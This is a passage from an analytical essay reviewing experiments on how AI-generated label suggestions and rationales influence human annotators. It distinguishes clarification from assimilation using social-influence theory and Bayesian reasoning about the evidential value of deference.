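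They found no difference in accuracy in a regression that adjusts for annotators' characteristics. Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the coefficients from an earlier version of the analysis. The requirement's coefficients were significant for corrections (−0.146) and overcorrection (−0.239), but not for undercorrection (0.106) or accuracy (0.049).

These coefficients describe only people who had no bonus and saw three correct values first. Averaged over all four combinations of bonus and early values, the coefficient for undercorrection is about 0.21, so the rise in accepted errors is probably real. The regression may show no gain in accuracy because it controls for time spent on the task. Beck notes that people took longer when they had to type corrections. If the requirement improved accuracy by making people spend longer on a table, controlling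 for time would hide some of the improvement. The unadjusted comparison of 68% with 66% is safer because it relies only on random assignment.

When Beck and colleagues published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, they removed the phrase about engagement from the abstract. The abstract still reports that people accepted incorrect suggestions more often, but it doesn't mention the fall in overcorrection. A project manager who read only the abstract might drop the requirement to correct rejected values in the hope of improving quality, although the data give no reason to expect an improvement. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those the first group rejects. This would make accepting and rejecting equally easy, but it might also bring back the false alarms.

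For annotation more broadly, the result means people can move closer to the model's answers without their labels getting worse. On a given project, this depends on how often the suggestions are right. Four of the seven suggestions here were wrong. With a more accurate model, people would have fewer errors to miss and more correct values to reject needlessly.

The bonus had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, or that £0.75 for one annotator in ten was too little to matter. In the dissertation's regression, the bonus was associated with a larger drop in corrections among people who had to type them, which Beck finds hard to interpret. This may well be due to chance, since the table has so many coefficients.

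### Early errors and early items

Seeing three wrong values at the start did not meaningfully change how people treated the other seven. This was surprising because a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

Annotators may have judged each table afresh, or they may have arrived with opinions about AI that three tables couldn't change. A simpler possibility is that many never noticed the early errors. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each table, so annotators had to spot the mistakes themselves, and they often missed the later ones.

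Early items affect how people score in some annotation tasks. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler ran 17 experiments in which 1,640 annotators scored the sentiment of reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive), without AI suggestions. Annotators gave lower scores overall when very positive food reviews came first, and higher scores when very negative ones did. Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, though the scores moved away from the opening reviews, probably because a good review seems less positive after three very positive ones.

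Annotators' average error was 19% higher on their first five reviews than on their last five, and it was still falling after fifteen. Toker and colleagues then had annotators begin with three calibration reviews, chosen by rules such as not starting with an extreme review. This reduced average error, measured above the minimum that whole-number scores allow, from 0.58 points to 0.47. Three random reviews reduced it only to 0.54. The rules came from data on food reviews but also reduced error on hotel reviews.

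The two results are compatible. An annotator scoring sentiment needs a sense of what separates a 3 from a 4, which the first few reviews help form, while one checking an emissions figure can find the number in the table regardless of the previous table. Also, Toker and colleagues changed the items that people saw first, while Beck and colleagues kept the items the same and changed only whether the supposed AI was right about them.

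Choosing "safety" or "education" for a library comment is more like scoring a review, because the annotator has to decide how directly a comment must mention danger before "safety" applies. If the model applies the label broadly to the first few comments, she might adopt its standard for the rest. Neither experiment tested this, so Beck and colleagues' null result doesn't show that interpretive tasks avoid the shift.

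### Attitudes toward AI

A week before the main task, Beck and colleagues surveyed crowdworkers about their attitudes to AI and automation, using six questions with seven-point scales. People who were more favourable to AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. The sceptical half rejected more values, including more correct ones, but caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall.

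In the dissertation's regression, an attitude at or above the median had a coefficient of 0.323 for undercorrection. So if a sceptical annotator would accept 30% of wrong values, an otherwise similar one with a more favourable attitude would accept about 37%.

Only 1,230 of the 2,784 annotators (44%) had taken the survey. The researchers invited all 3,187 people who completed it, but only 39% finished the annotation task, so the researchers filled the remaining places with people whose attitudes they didn't know. Those people accepted wrong values about as often as the AI enthusiasts did. If they are typical crowdworkers, as Beck and colleagues suggest, most annotation projects use less vigilant annotators.

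Attitudes also can't be assigned at random. People who distrust AI may be more willing to disagree with anyone, or may know more about company reports, and either could explain their better scores. Making annotators more sceptical would therefore not necessarily make them more accurate. Scepticism would probably have helped less if most of the suggestions had been right, because rejecting more suggestions improves accuracy only when those suggestions are wrong.

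Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but the coefficients in the dissertation don't support this very well. The difference in undercorrection between Black and Asian American annotators was 0.743, more than twice the difference for attitudes, although some other demographic differences were smaller.

The fastest quarter of annotators also accepted more wrong values. Relative to that group, the three slower quarters had similar coefficients, between −0.55 and −0.66, so extra time beyond a moderate pace didn't seem to help. Annotators had no time limit, so this may only show that careless people finish early. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which anchoring increased when people had less time to make AI-assisted decisions, but that study was not about annotation.

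### Errors that require knowing the rules

How often annotators caught errors depended far more on the kind of error than on any of the conditions Beck and colleagues varied. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors in which the value came from the wrong cell. One company's table listed Scope 3 emissions of 869 tonnes for 2019 and 533 for 2020, so giving 869 for 2020 would be such an error. When annotators had to understand the annotation rules to see that a value was wrong, they caught only 31%.

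Misunderstanding the rules also led people to reject correct values. In a table from BlackBerry, annotators could recognise a correct value only if they knew two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions, and just 21% accepted it. Difficulty therefore doesn't always make people more likely to accept the suggestion. The BlackBerry value probably looked wrong to people who half understood the rules, whereas the values that broke the rules looked fine.

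At most seven of the ten tables contained errors, and these were of four kinds, so one unusually confusing table could account for much of the drop to 31%. The study had no unaided group, so it's also unclear whether people deferred to the AI or would have made the same mistake alone. If they would have made it anyway, the problem is their training, and hiding the AI's suggestion wouldn't solve it.

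Still, the pattern is worrying for codebooks with long definitions. An annotator can spot a misquoted number at a glance, but it takes longer to notice that a comment with the suggested label "safety" mentions only an inconvenience when the definition requires an argument about physical danger. The values in this experiment came with no rationale, and adding one could make a rule-breaking label either easier to catch or more convincing.

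### Changing the display or warning people

Making a suggestion more prominent may not increase its influence. Schroeder and colleagues tried three displays with GPT-4, which differed little in how helpful annotators found them, and overlap with the model was high under all three.

A project might instead warn annotators about anchoring. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six analysts who labelled school improvement plans, in which principals set out their goals and how they will measure progress. The analysts marked which of 13 topics, such as "Attendance" or "Curriculum", appeared in each section. They worked alone on some plans, with an LLM's labels on others, and with the labels plus a warning on the rest.

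The prominent warning explained anchoring bias, mentioned evidence that LLM suggestions cause it, and asked the analysts to be "extra critical".

| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the LLM | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Average kappa between analysts | .57 | .71 | .69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Without the warning, suggestions closed about 41% of the gap between the analysts and the LLM, compared with about 37% with it. The warned analysts also worked fastest, although being extra critical would normally take more time.

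In an earlier stage, pairs of analysts had drawn up their own lists of topics. The pair who had seen the LLM's list with a warning produced 11 topics, 7 of which matched the LLM's. The pair who had seen it without a warning produced 8, 3 of which matched. With only two people in each condition, this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the warning reduced the LLM's influence.

All the analysts worked in the same order, first alone, then with suggestions, then with the warning, so the gain in speed may come from practice. Two of them had received the warning in the earlier stage, which could have affected how they treated the suggestions that came without one. The kappas average only two pairs of analysts, and with the warning added, agreement rose from .72 to .79 in one pair and fell from .69 to .59 in the other.

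Akter and colleagues also tested whether suggestions changed how often analysts assigned each of the 13 topics, and found no significant differences. They take this as a sign that analysts didn't rely on the LLM significantly more, but the test can miss such reliance. If an analyst moves "Curriculum" from one section to another to match the LLM, the topic's frequency stays the same while her agreement with the LLM rises. The test was also too weak to detect moderate changes in frequency. For "Academic Assessments", which analysts working alone assigned about 20% of the time, a change of less than about 13 percentage points would not have been significant.

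Warning annotators about anchoring may help a little, but probably not much, because an annotator who knows about anchoring still can't tell which of her labels it has affected. Asking her to label each item before she sees the model's suggestion doesn't depend on her noticing the effect.

### The evidence for each condition

In the table below, evidence is experimental if researchers assigned the condition, and correlational if they compared people, items or studies that already differed. Most of the experimental results concern one task each, and three come from the emissions tables, where every item had a right answer.

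| Condition | Evidence | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to correct | Experimental | People accept more suggestions, with no loss of accuracy | Beck and colleagues |
| Early errors by the AI | Experimental | No clear effect on emissions tables, untested on interpretive tasks | Beck and colleagues |
| Bonus for accuracy | Experimental | No clear effect | Beck and colleagues |
| Strength of display | Experimental | High overlap with the model whether labels are listed or highlighted | Schroeder and colleagues |
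| Disclosure that suggestions come from AI | Experimental | High overlap with or without disclosure | Schroeder and colleagues |
| Warning about anchoring | Experimental, but only six analysts | Little or no reduction in agreement with the model | Akter and colleagues |
| Attitude toward AI | Correlational, known for 44% of annotators | Favourable people accept more errors | Beck and colleagues |
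| Expertise | Correlational, across different tasks | Four policy experts adopted suggestions about as often as crowdworkers | Choi and colleagues, Schroeder and colleagues |
| Ambiguity of the item | Correlational, across different tasks | Larger shifts on interpretive tasks than on factual ones | Comparison of the studies in the previous section |
| Time pressure | Missing for annotation | The fastest annotators accept more errors, but nobody set a time limit | Beck and colleagues |

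## Clarification and assimilation defined and told apart

When an annotator changes her label for the library comment from "education" to "safety" after seeing the model's suggestion, she may have noticed the bus stop or deferred to the model. Uptake, overlap and kappa are the same in both cases, so none of the experiments described so far can show which happened.

### What explains the revision

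A revision is clarification when the annotator changes her label because the model's suggestion drew her attention to something in the item or codebook that supports the new label by her own standards. It is assimilation when she changes her label only because the model proposed the new one.

Neither definition depends on whether the new label is correct or matches the model's. If clarification meant changing to a better label, nobody could identify it on interpretive tasks, where competent people disagree about which label is better. And if assimilation meant ending up with the model's label, an annotator who was persuaded by a good argument would count as having deferred.

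Two hypothetical questions help to apply the definitions. Would she have switched to "safety" if a colleague had underlined "bus stop" without comment? Would she have switched if the model had given its label without a rationale? The revision is clarification if only the underlining would have been enough, and assimilation if only the bare label would have been.

Sometimes either the bus stop or the model's endorsement would have been enough to change her label, so neither "clarification" nor "assimilation" fits well. In other cases she needed both, because the bus stop made "safety" look possible and the model's endorsement persuaded her to choose it. I suspect such mixtures are common on contested items, so it is often more sensible to ask how much of a shift is clarification than to classify every revision as one or the other.

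Some revisions are neither clarification nor assimilation, because people change their minds when they look at an item a second time, with or without a model. An experiment can measure this with a re-reading control, in which annotators reconsider their labels without seeing model output.

### Older ideas about influence

The social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew a related distinction in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence leads a person to conform to others' expectations, while informational influence leads them to accept what others tell them as evidence about reality.

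They tested this on 101 students with a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Students had to say which of three lines was as long as a given line. The task is easy, but on 24 of 36 judgements, everyone else in the session appeared to give the same wrong answer. Some students sat face to face with the others, who were working for the experimenters, and made an average of 7.08 errors by agreeing with them. Other students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' answers. These students made an average of 5.92 errors. When the experimenters told students behind partitions that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47, and about half of these students mentioned feeling an obligation to the group.

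The prize increased normative influence. The errors that remained without it look partly informational, since Asch's subjects had averaged less than one error when working alone. Some may still have been normative, because many students behind the partitions hadn't realised that their answers were anonymous.

Deutsch and Gerard thought that a machine could exert informational influence too. Someone who compares two lines by eye may well change her answer when a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result, and she wouldn't be doing so to win approval. Most of a model's influence on annotators is probably informational as well. But informational influence covers both assimilation, as when an annotator takes the model's label as evidence, just as she would the instrument's reading, and clarification, as when the model's rationale directs her to a sentence she missed.

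Kelman's *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) restates a three-part model he first tested in the 1950s. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, she accepts it to maintain a relationship that is part of how she sees herself. In internalisation, she accepts it because the new belief or behaviour fits her own values.

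In Kelman's 1958 test, Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled out three questionnaires, which differed in whether the speaker would see the answers and whether the situation kept the speaker in mind. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a changed attitude only when he could see their answers. Students who heard the attractive speaker showed one only when they had him in mind. The credible speaker's influence did not depend on either condition.

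An annotator complies if she keeps the label "safety" because her manager checks how often she matches the model. This is assimilation, since the model's proposal, rather than the comment, explains her label. Identification seems less likely with a model, though an annotator who prides herself on working well with AI might show something similar.

Internalisation is different from clarification, though the two seem similar. In Kelman's account, it depends on the source's credibility and on fit with the person's values. Suppose the model applies "safety" very broadly, and an annotator who values consistency adopts the same standard because she considers the model an expert. She will keep applying it when nobody is watching and the model is switched off, even though neither the comments nor the codebook supported it.

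Unlike all of these, anchoring does not depend on the annotator's opinion of the source, so the first label she sees can influence her even if she thinks the model is useless. The result is usually assimilation, but an anchor can also direct her attention. After reading "safety", she may look for danger, find the bus stop and never consider the homework. This is clarification by the definition above because the bus stop does support her label, so clarification can still come from a one-sided reading.

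Learning is a lasting change in how an annotator labels. It can follow from either clarification or assimilation, but a clarification about one overlooked sentence may not affect how the annotator labels the next comment.

### Hard cases

The annotator switches to the model's label, "safety", without rereading the item, and an expert panel later decides that "safety" is correct. This is assimilation, because she deferred to the model. The change improves the dataset, but next time she will accept a wrong label from the model just as readily.

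If the panel decides that "safety" requires an explicit statement of danger, the label is wrong for this comment. Another annotator had adopted it after rereading the comment, weighing the bus stop against the homework, and concluding that an implied danger was enough. Her revision is clarification because she had a reason for it, even though it made her label wrong. Hiding the model's suggestions would be a poor remedy, since her error came from a vague definition.

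Suppose a rationale misquotes the comment by including the words "after dark", which appear nowhere in it, in a description of children waiting. If an annotator accepts this without checking and changes her label, the revision is assimilation, because her reason comes from the model's report and is not in the comment. If she checks the comment, doesn't find the words and notices the bus stop instead, the revision is clarification, prompted by a faulty rationale.

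Annotators who write their own labels may keep their judgement and borrow only a better phrase. The annotator in Najera and colleagues' study said that a model's label guided a change from "Rules will restrict convenience stores' ability to operate" to "Unworkable requirements for convenience stores". If the two phrases express the same judgement, the annotator did not revise it, but a program that compares wording would still record convergence.

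The model's rationale draws an annotator's attention to the bus stop, and she decides that the comment is really about children having nowhere else to study. She changes her label from "education" to "access", which the model never proposed. This is clarification without convergence. But if she picked "access" only because the model's disagreement made her doubt herself, the change fits neither definition, because the model influenced her without supplying her reason or her new label.

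**Deference to a model with a good record.** An annotator knows that the model has been right on 90% of similar comments and that she has been right on 75%, so she adopts its label, "safety". Her reason is an excellent one for trusting the model, but it doesn't depend on the comment's content. This is therefore also assimilation, and the term shouldn't be taken as an accusation.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a similar difference in how a novice can learn from an expert's argument. In direct justification, the novice gains grounds for believing the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she can't assess the premises but infers from how well the expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject. Similarly, an annotator can check what a rationale says about the bus stop, or she can trust the label because the rationale reads well. Goldman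 warns that a polished performance is a poor guide to expertise.

### The argument that convergence is contamination

Researchers who see labels move toward a model's suggestions may conclude that the suggestions have spoiled the data. Their argument might run as follows.

1. The project collects human labels to learn how people read the items.
2. Some labels shifted because annotators saw the model's output.
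3. A shift caused by assistance cannot be a reading of the item.
4. So the shifted labels do not show how people read the items, and the model has contaminated the data.

Experiments with random assignment support the claim that assistance causes labels to shift, but a shift caused by assistance can still be a reading of the item. If a rationale makes an annotator notice a sentence, and the sentence leads her to a new label, the rationale caused the shift but the new label is still her reading. Codebooks, training sessions and examples also change how people label, and researchers don't usually call that contamination. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators had overlooked the Italian sentence that implied a vegetarian speaker, and it would be strange to count only their original labels as genuine readings.

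A defender could limit the argument to projects meant to measure how people read the items unaided. For example, a website's staff who want to know how ordinary visitors will take a post should not point out to annotators things that visitors would miss. This narrower argument does not apply to a team that wants the best-supported label for each comment, because missing a sentence makes the unaided label worse.

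Assisted labels differ from unaided ones even when every revision is clarification, because five annotators who read the same rationale tend to notice and overlook the same sentences.

### The argument that the human had the last word

The opposite argument defends assisted labels by appeal to the annotator's control over them.

1. The annotator saw the item, the codebook and the suggestion, and could have rejected the suggestion.
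2. Someone who could have rejected a label but kept it has assessed it independently.
3. A label that a person has assessed independently is a human judgement.
4. So the assisted labels are human judgements and can serve wherever unaided ones would.

Projects that treat corrected model output as human annotation rely on something like this, though Langner and colleagues did run a blind round before adopting that method.

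Being able to reject a label does not guarantee an independent assessment. Deutsch and Gerard's students always made the final decision about their own answers. In the half of the trials where the lines stayed in view as they answered, students behind partitions still followed the others into an average of 2.77 errors out of a possible 12. Beck and colleagues' annotators were all free to reject any emissions figure, yet those who liked AI more accepted more of the wrong ones. Because they all had the same freedom, it can't explain why some assessed the figures better than others.

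"Human judgement" is also ambiguous, since it can mean endorsing a label or working it out. A person who approves a label endorses it and can fairly be held responsible for it, as a manager is for a report she signs. The argument establishes endorsement, which may be enough for a project that only needs someone to be accountable. Researchers who use human labels to test a model need more than endorsement, because the model's own answers can't show where it goes wrong, even if a person has approved them.

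### When deference is rational but adds no second opinion

An annotator who defers to a model that has been right 90% of the time is behaving sensibly. But if the project hired her to give a second opinion, deferring defeats that purpose.

In a hypothetical example, the question is whether "safety" applies to a comment. Each comment has a settled yes-or-no answer, and the answer is yes for half of them. The model is right 90% of the time and the unaided annotator is right 75% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Their mistakes are unrelated.

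She reads a comment and thinks that "safety" does not apply, but the model applies that label. Her own reading makes the odds 3 to 1 against "safety". The model's answer multiplies the odds in favour by $0.90/0.10 = 9$, which gives $\frac{1}{3} \times 9 = 3$, or 3 to 1 in favour. That is a probability of 75%, so she should switch. The same calculation applies to every disagreement, so she does best by always following the model, which raises her accuracy from 75% to 90%.

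The researcher's position is different, because he already has the model's label. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that "safety" applies, $M$ the model's saying so and $A$ the annotator's saying so. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid M, A)}{P(\neg H \mid M, A)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(M \mid H)}{P(M \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid M, H)}{P(A \mid M, \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is what the annotator's label adds, and it compares how likely she is to agree with the model when the model is right and when it is wrong. The first two fractions come to 9, so the researcher is 90% sure of "safety" before he sees her label.

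| Annotator who also says "safety" | Last fraction | Probability that "safety" applies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without seeing the model's answer | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | 96% |
| Always follows the model | 1/1 = 1 | 90% |
| Follows the model 80% of the time, whether or not it is right | 0.80/0.80 = 1 | 90% |
| Checks the model's answer, catches half its mistakes and never rejects a correct answer | 1/0.50 = 2 | 95% |

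Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone who is equally likely to follow a source whether it is right or wrong. The annotator who follows the model 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, is one. Neither her agreement nor her dissent is evidence about the comment, though a project manager might take the fifth of suggestions she rejects as proof that she is paying attention.

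Over 1,000 comments, the annotator who always follows the model labels about 900 correctly, and the one who works alone labels about 750 correctly. The annotator who works alone disputes 75 of the model's about 100 mistakes, along with 225 of its correct answers. The one who always follows the model disputes none of its answers, so her labels are more accurate but useless for checking the model.

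The annotator who checks shows that a second opinion can have value without being completely independent. Goldman allows that a person may reach a belief through someone else's reasons, provided she considers what might defeat them and could have ended up disagreeing. Clarification can meet these conditions.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, puts the same idea in terms of prediction. If a researcher who knows the model's label could have predicted the annotator's label with certainty, the annotator's label adds no evidence. This can happen without copying. In one of his examples, millions of people judge a chick's sex by the same rule, which they never misapply, and their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. The last row of the table is based on his example of a student who copies another's exam answers but has an even chance of catching each mistake.

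Some philosophers think that dependent opinions can still count. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses Jennifer Lackey's objection that someone who copies only from sources she has found reliable gives us evidence about those sources. He replies that the evidence is the copier's favourable assessment, and that her copying adds nothing once we know about it. So an annotator who studied the model's record before deferring to it has produced useful evidence, but the project should report her assessment once, as evidence about the model, instead of counting it again with every label.

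On interpretive tasks there may be no fact for $H$ to represent, but the point about prediction still applies. Researchers ask several people for a comment's main argument partly to find out how many readings it supports. If all five annotators say "safety" because the model did, the researchers learn about only one reading. Deutsch and Gerard wrote that consensus is "likely to be an empty achievement" unless groups encourage their members to express independent judgements.

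Their experiment also suggests a remedy. Students behind partitions who first wrote their own answer on paper made 1.37 errors on average, compared with 5.92 for those who wrote nothing. Writing on an erasable pad that nobody else would see reduced the average only to 3.90, so part of the benefit seems to have come from students feeling that others could hold them to their answer. An annotator who commits to "education" might also resist a good reason to change her label. Storing her first label preserves a second opinion, but if she later refuses to revise it, that doesn't prove she weighed the model's reasons.

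### Four signs of clarification

Nobody can directly observe why an annotator changed her label. But if something in the item or codebook explains the change, four things should tend to follow.

**The revision depends on the quality of the reasons.** If the bus stop persuaded her, a rationale that pointed to nothing relevant should have failed to. Researchers can test this by keeping the suggested label and making the rationale worse. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) describes a simple version, in which annotators judged explanations of why a sentence in a story summary needed rewriting. Three explanations were nonsensical decoys, and annotators marked them wrong in 5 of 6 instances. That is encouraging, but six judgements are very few, and nonsense is much easier to reject than a plausible mistake.

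Annotators can also be sensitive to reasons in Goldman's indirect way, where a better argument raises their trust in the model. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. The odds of switching were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. A detailed explanation gives people more to check, but it also looks more authoritative, so we can't tell from this difference alone which of the two mattered.

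**The revision does not follow a swapped suggestion.** In a swapped-suggestion test, some annotators see an equally fluent argument for a different label. If annotators adopt "safety" when the model suggests it and "cost" when the model suggests that instead, the suggestion is probably causing the revision, because nothing in the library comment is about money.

The choice of swapped label matters. If it is "education", an annotator might follow the suggestion because the rationale reminded her of the homework. She would then follow both suggestions for good reasons, and the test would wrongly count her as deferring. If the swapped label is absurd, her refusal shows only that her deference has limits. An annotator who ignores all suggestions would also pass the test, even though they clarified nothing for her.

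**The revision carries over to new items without the model.** An annotator who understands that an implied danger can count as "safety" should apply that understanding to the next comment about an unlit path, even with the model switched off. If she returns to her old labelling, her revision may have depended on the model's presence.

But assimilation can also last, as Kelman's account of internalisation implies. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices between faces, and the false choices carried over into later ones. In others, researchers secretly reversed the political attitudes people had reported, which changed how they intended to vote. Clarification can also leave no lasting effect. If the rationale showed her one sentence she had overlooked, there may be no general lesson to carry over.

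**The annotator can state the revision as a rule that unexposed annotators accept.** Unexposed annotators have seen no model output for the task. The rule might be "apply 'safety' when a comment describes people in a dangerous place, even if it doesn't mention the danger". If unexposed annotators who don't know where the rule came from find it a fair interpretation of the codebook, it has support independent of the model's output.

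Their approval shows that the rule is reasonable, but not that it caused the revision. People are very good at supplying reasons for a choice afterwards. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI-written answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. Their justifications for the swapped answers were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for their real choices. One participant chose an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but after the swap praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Conversely, a skilled annotator may see that a comment fits a label long before she can put the rule into words.

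Worsened rationales and swapped suggestions usually require comparisons between groups. They can show that clarification explains more of the shift in one group than in another, but not why a particular annotator revised her label. Carry-over and a stated rule are evidence about an individual, but neither identifies the cause of her revision. A persuasive case for clarification would therefore combine both kinds of evidence. Annotators would follow good rationales and reject equally fluent ones for labels that the item doesn't support, and they would then label new items by a rule that unexposed colleagues accept.

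## Whether rationales inform annotators or persuade them

An annotator who follows good rationales and rejects equally fluent bad ones is probably judging the reasons for herself. Several experiments have tested this by giving people fluent reasons for wrong answers. How to read the results depends on what the reasons contribute. Any of these sentences could accompany the label "safety" on the library comment:

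- "The writer says the children will be at the bus stop, which is beside a road." This points to evidence in the comment.
- "In winter it is dark soon after school, so drivers may not see them." This adds a consideration that the annotator may not have thought of.
- "After careful comparison with every definition in the codebook, 'safety' is clearly the best fit." This only makes the label seem more credible.

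The annotator's switch to "safety" is clarification if she made it because she checked the comment and found the bus stop, but assimilation if it was because of the model's claim that it compared every definition. The sentence about winter is harder to classify because the writer may have had dark evenings in mind, or the model may have added its own argument against closing the library. Under the codebook, annotators label what the writer argues, so a danger the model introduced shouldn't count. But once the annotator has pictured the dark road, the comment may well seem more about safety than before.

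### Arguments for and against the same answers

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could change people's judgements by arguing for or against an answer, regardless of its merits. They took 100 questions from Social IQA, which covers social situations, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. They paired each question with its correct answer and with one wrong answer, making 200 question-answer pairs.

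GPT-4o wrote one rationale for each answer and one against it, each at most two sentences long. The researchers prompted it to argue its side "no matter what" and to be as creative as needed. They chose GPT-4o over three other models because four annotators most often picked its rationales as the most believable.

People then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Five people rated each pair with the rationale for it, five with the rationale against it and five with both, giving 3,000 new ratings. For comparison, Palta and colleagues used 1,000 ratings without rationales from a 2024 study. The table gives mean ratings, with the change from the no-rationale mean in brackets. The no-rationale means are calculated from the other published figures.

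| Answers | No rationale | Rationale for | Rationale against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, correct | 4.1 | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.72 (−1.39) | 3.36 (−0.75) |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.3 | 2.81 (+0.47) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 2.39 (+0.05) |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.4 | 3.91 (−0.44) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 3.70 (−0.65) |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.4 | 2.86 (+0.45) | 1.96 (−0.45) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

Rationales against correct answers caused the largest changes in the table, though they should have had little effect if only sound arguments persuaded people. Wrong answers gained almost half a point with a GPT-4o rationale for them and lost about as much with one against them. The question and answer were the same each time, and only the side the researchers had assigned to GPT-4o differed. The assigned side is no evidence about the answer, so fluent rationales must be able to change judgements whether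 or not the answer deserves it. On Social IQA, wrong answers with a rationale for them scored slightly higher (2.81) than correct answers with a rationale against them (2.72).

Some of the rationales were reasonable. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for it by saying that bedrooms are private, and against it by saying that many people share one. Other rationales were poor. One item said that Riley was keeping warm under a blanket and asked what Riley needed to do before this. GPT-4o argued against "get a blanket from the closet" by saying that Riley already had the blanket, so any fetching must have happened earlier, even though the question asked what Riley needed to do earlier. The mean rating still fell by 3.2 points, although a single item with five raters per condition is weak evidence.

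Changing a rating after reading a one-sided argument can be reasonable. Palta and colleagues point out that a dropped glass might bounce if it lands on a rubber mat, and someone who hadn't thought of that has a reason to be a bit less sure that the glass will break. But if a model's rationales always support its own label, annotators see reasons for only one side and will tend to adjust only in that direction.

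Oddly, arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. If someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is "plausible", a listener may infer that it is no better than plausible. In one item, a teacher was playing the piano to students in the "music room". GPT-4o called this plausible because schools usually keep pianos there, and the rating fell by one point.

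Palta and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is possible. The scale's middle option, 3, was labelled "plausible", and the prompt asked GPT-4o to argue that answers were plausible. With these rationales, people's ratings of correct answers fell toward 3 and their ratings of wrong answers rose toward it, as if they had read the rationale as recommending a 3. When the researchers gave the same rationales to 17 LLMs, the models' average ratings of correct answers went up. Under either explanation, the human ratings are a poor guide to how people respond when a model defends a category label, because a label such as "safety" has no middle option.

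Different people rated each condition, so the experiment doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The ratings without rationales came from the earlier study, whose raters may have been stricter or more generous. Comparing the ratings given with rationales for and against an answer avoids this problem, since all of those ratings were new. The differences are 1.12 and 0.63 points for correct answers and 0.96 and 0.90 for wrong ones. The finding that the assigned side matters is therefore more reliable than the exact drop of 1.39.

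The instructions also asked people to consider the explanation, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought the task required it. Plausibility ratings differ from category labels, since a person could lower "bedroom" from 5 to 3 and still choose it over every other answer.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Palta and colleagues varied which side the model argued. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, always had the model argue for its own prediction and varied how persuasive its explanations were meant to be.

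In the experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Each participant saw a table of facts about 20 individuals, such as a student's absences and weekly study time, along with GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, then learned whether they were right.

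The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate and more reliant on the AI. The results were different:

- **Accuracy** did not differ significantly between the four groups.
- **Reliance**, the share of predictions that people followed, was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with none. The rise with somewhat persuasive explanations narrowly missed significance, and extreme persuasion seemed to work less well.
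- **Confidence** tracked accuracy about equally well with and without explanations.

People who saw the AI's rationale followed its predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate, even though the AI was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

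Neutral explanations increased reliance the most, so a project can't make rationales safe just by asking the model for a neutral tone. Extreme persuasion may have put people off because those explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language. People who saw them also took the longest to answer, even though the timer started only after the whole text had appeared.

Two features of the task limit how far its results apply to annotation. Participants found out after every decision whether the AI had been right, which annotators rarely do, and this may have kept their reliance on it down. Also, no one can tell from a student's absences and study time whether she passed, so the explanation could offer an interpretation of the facts in the table but no conclusive evidence.

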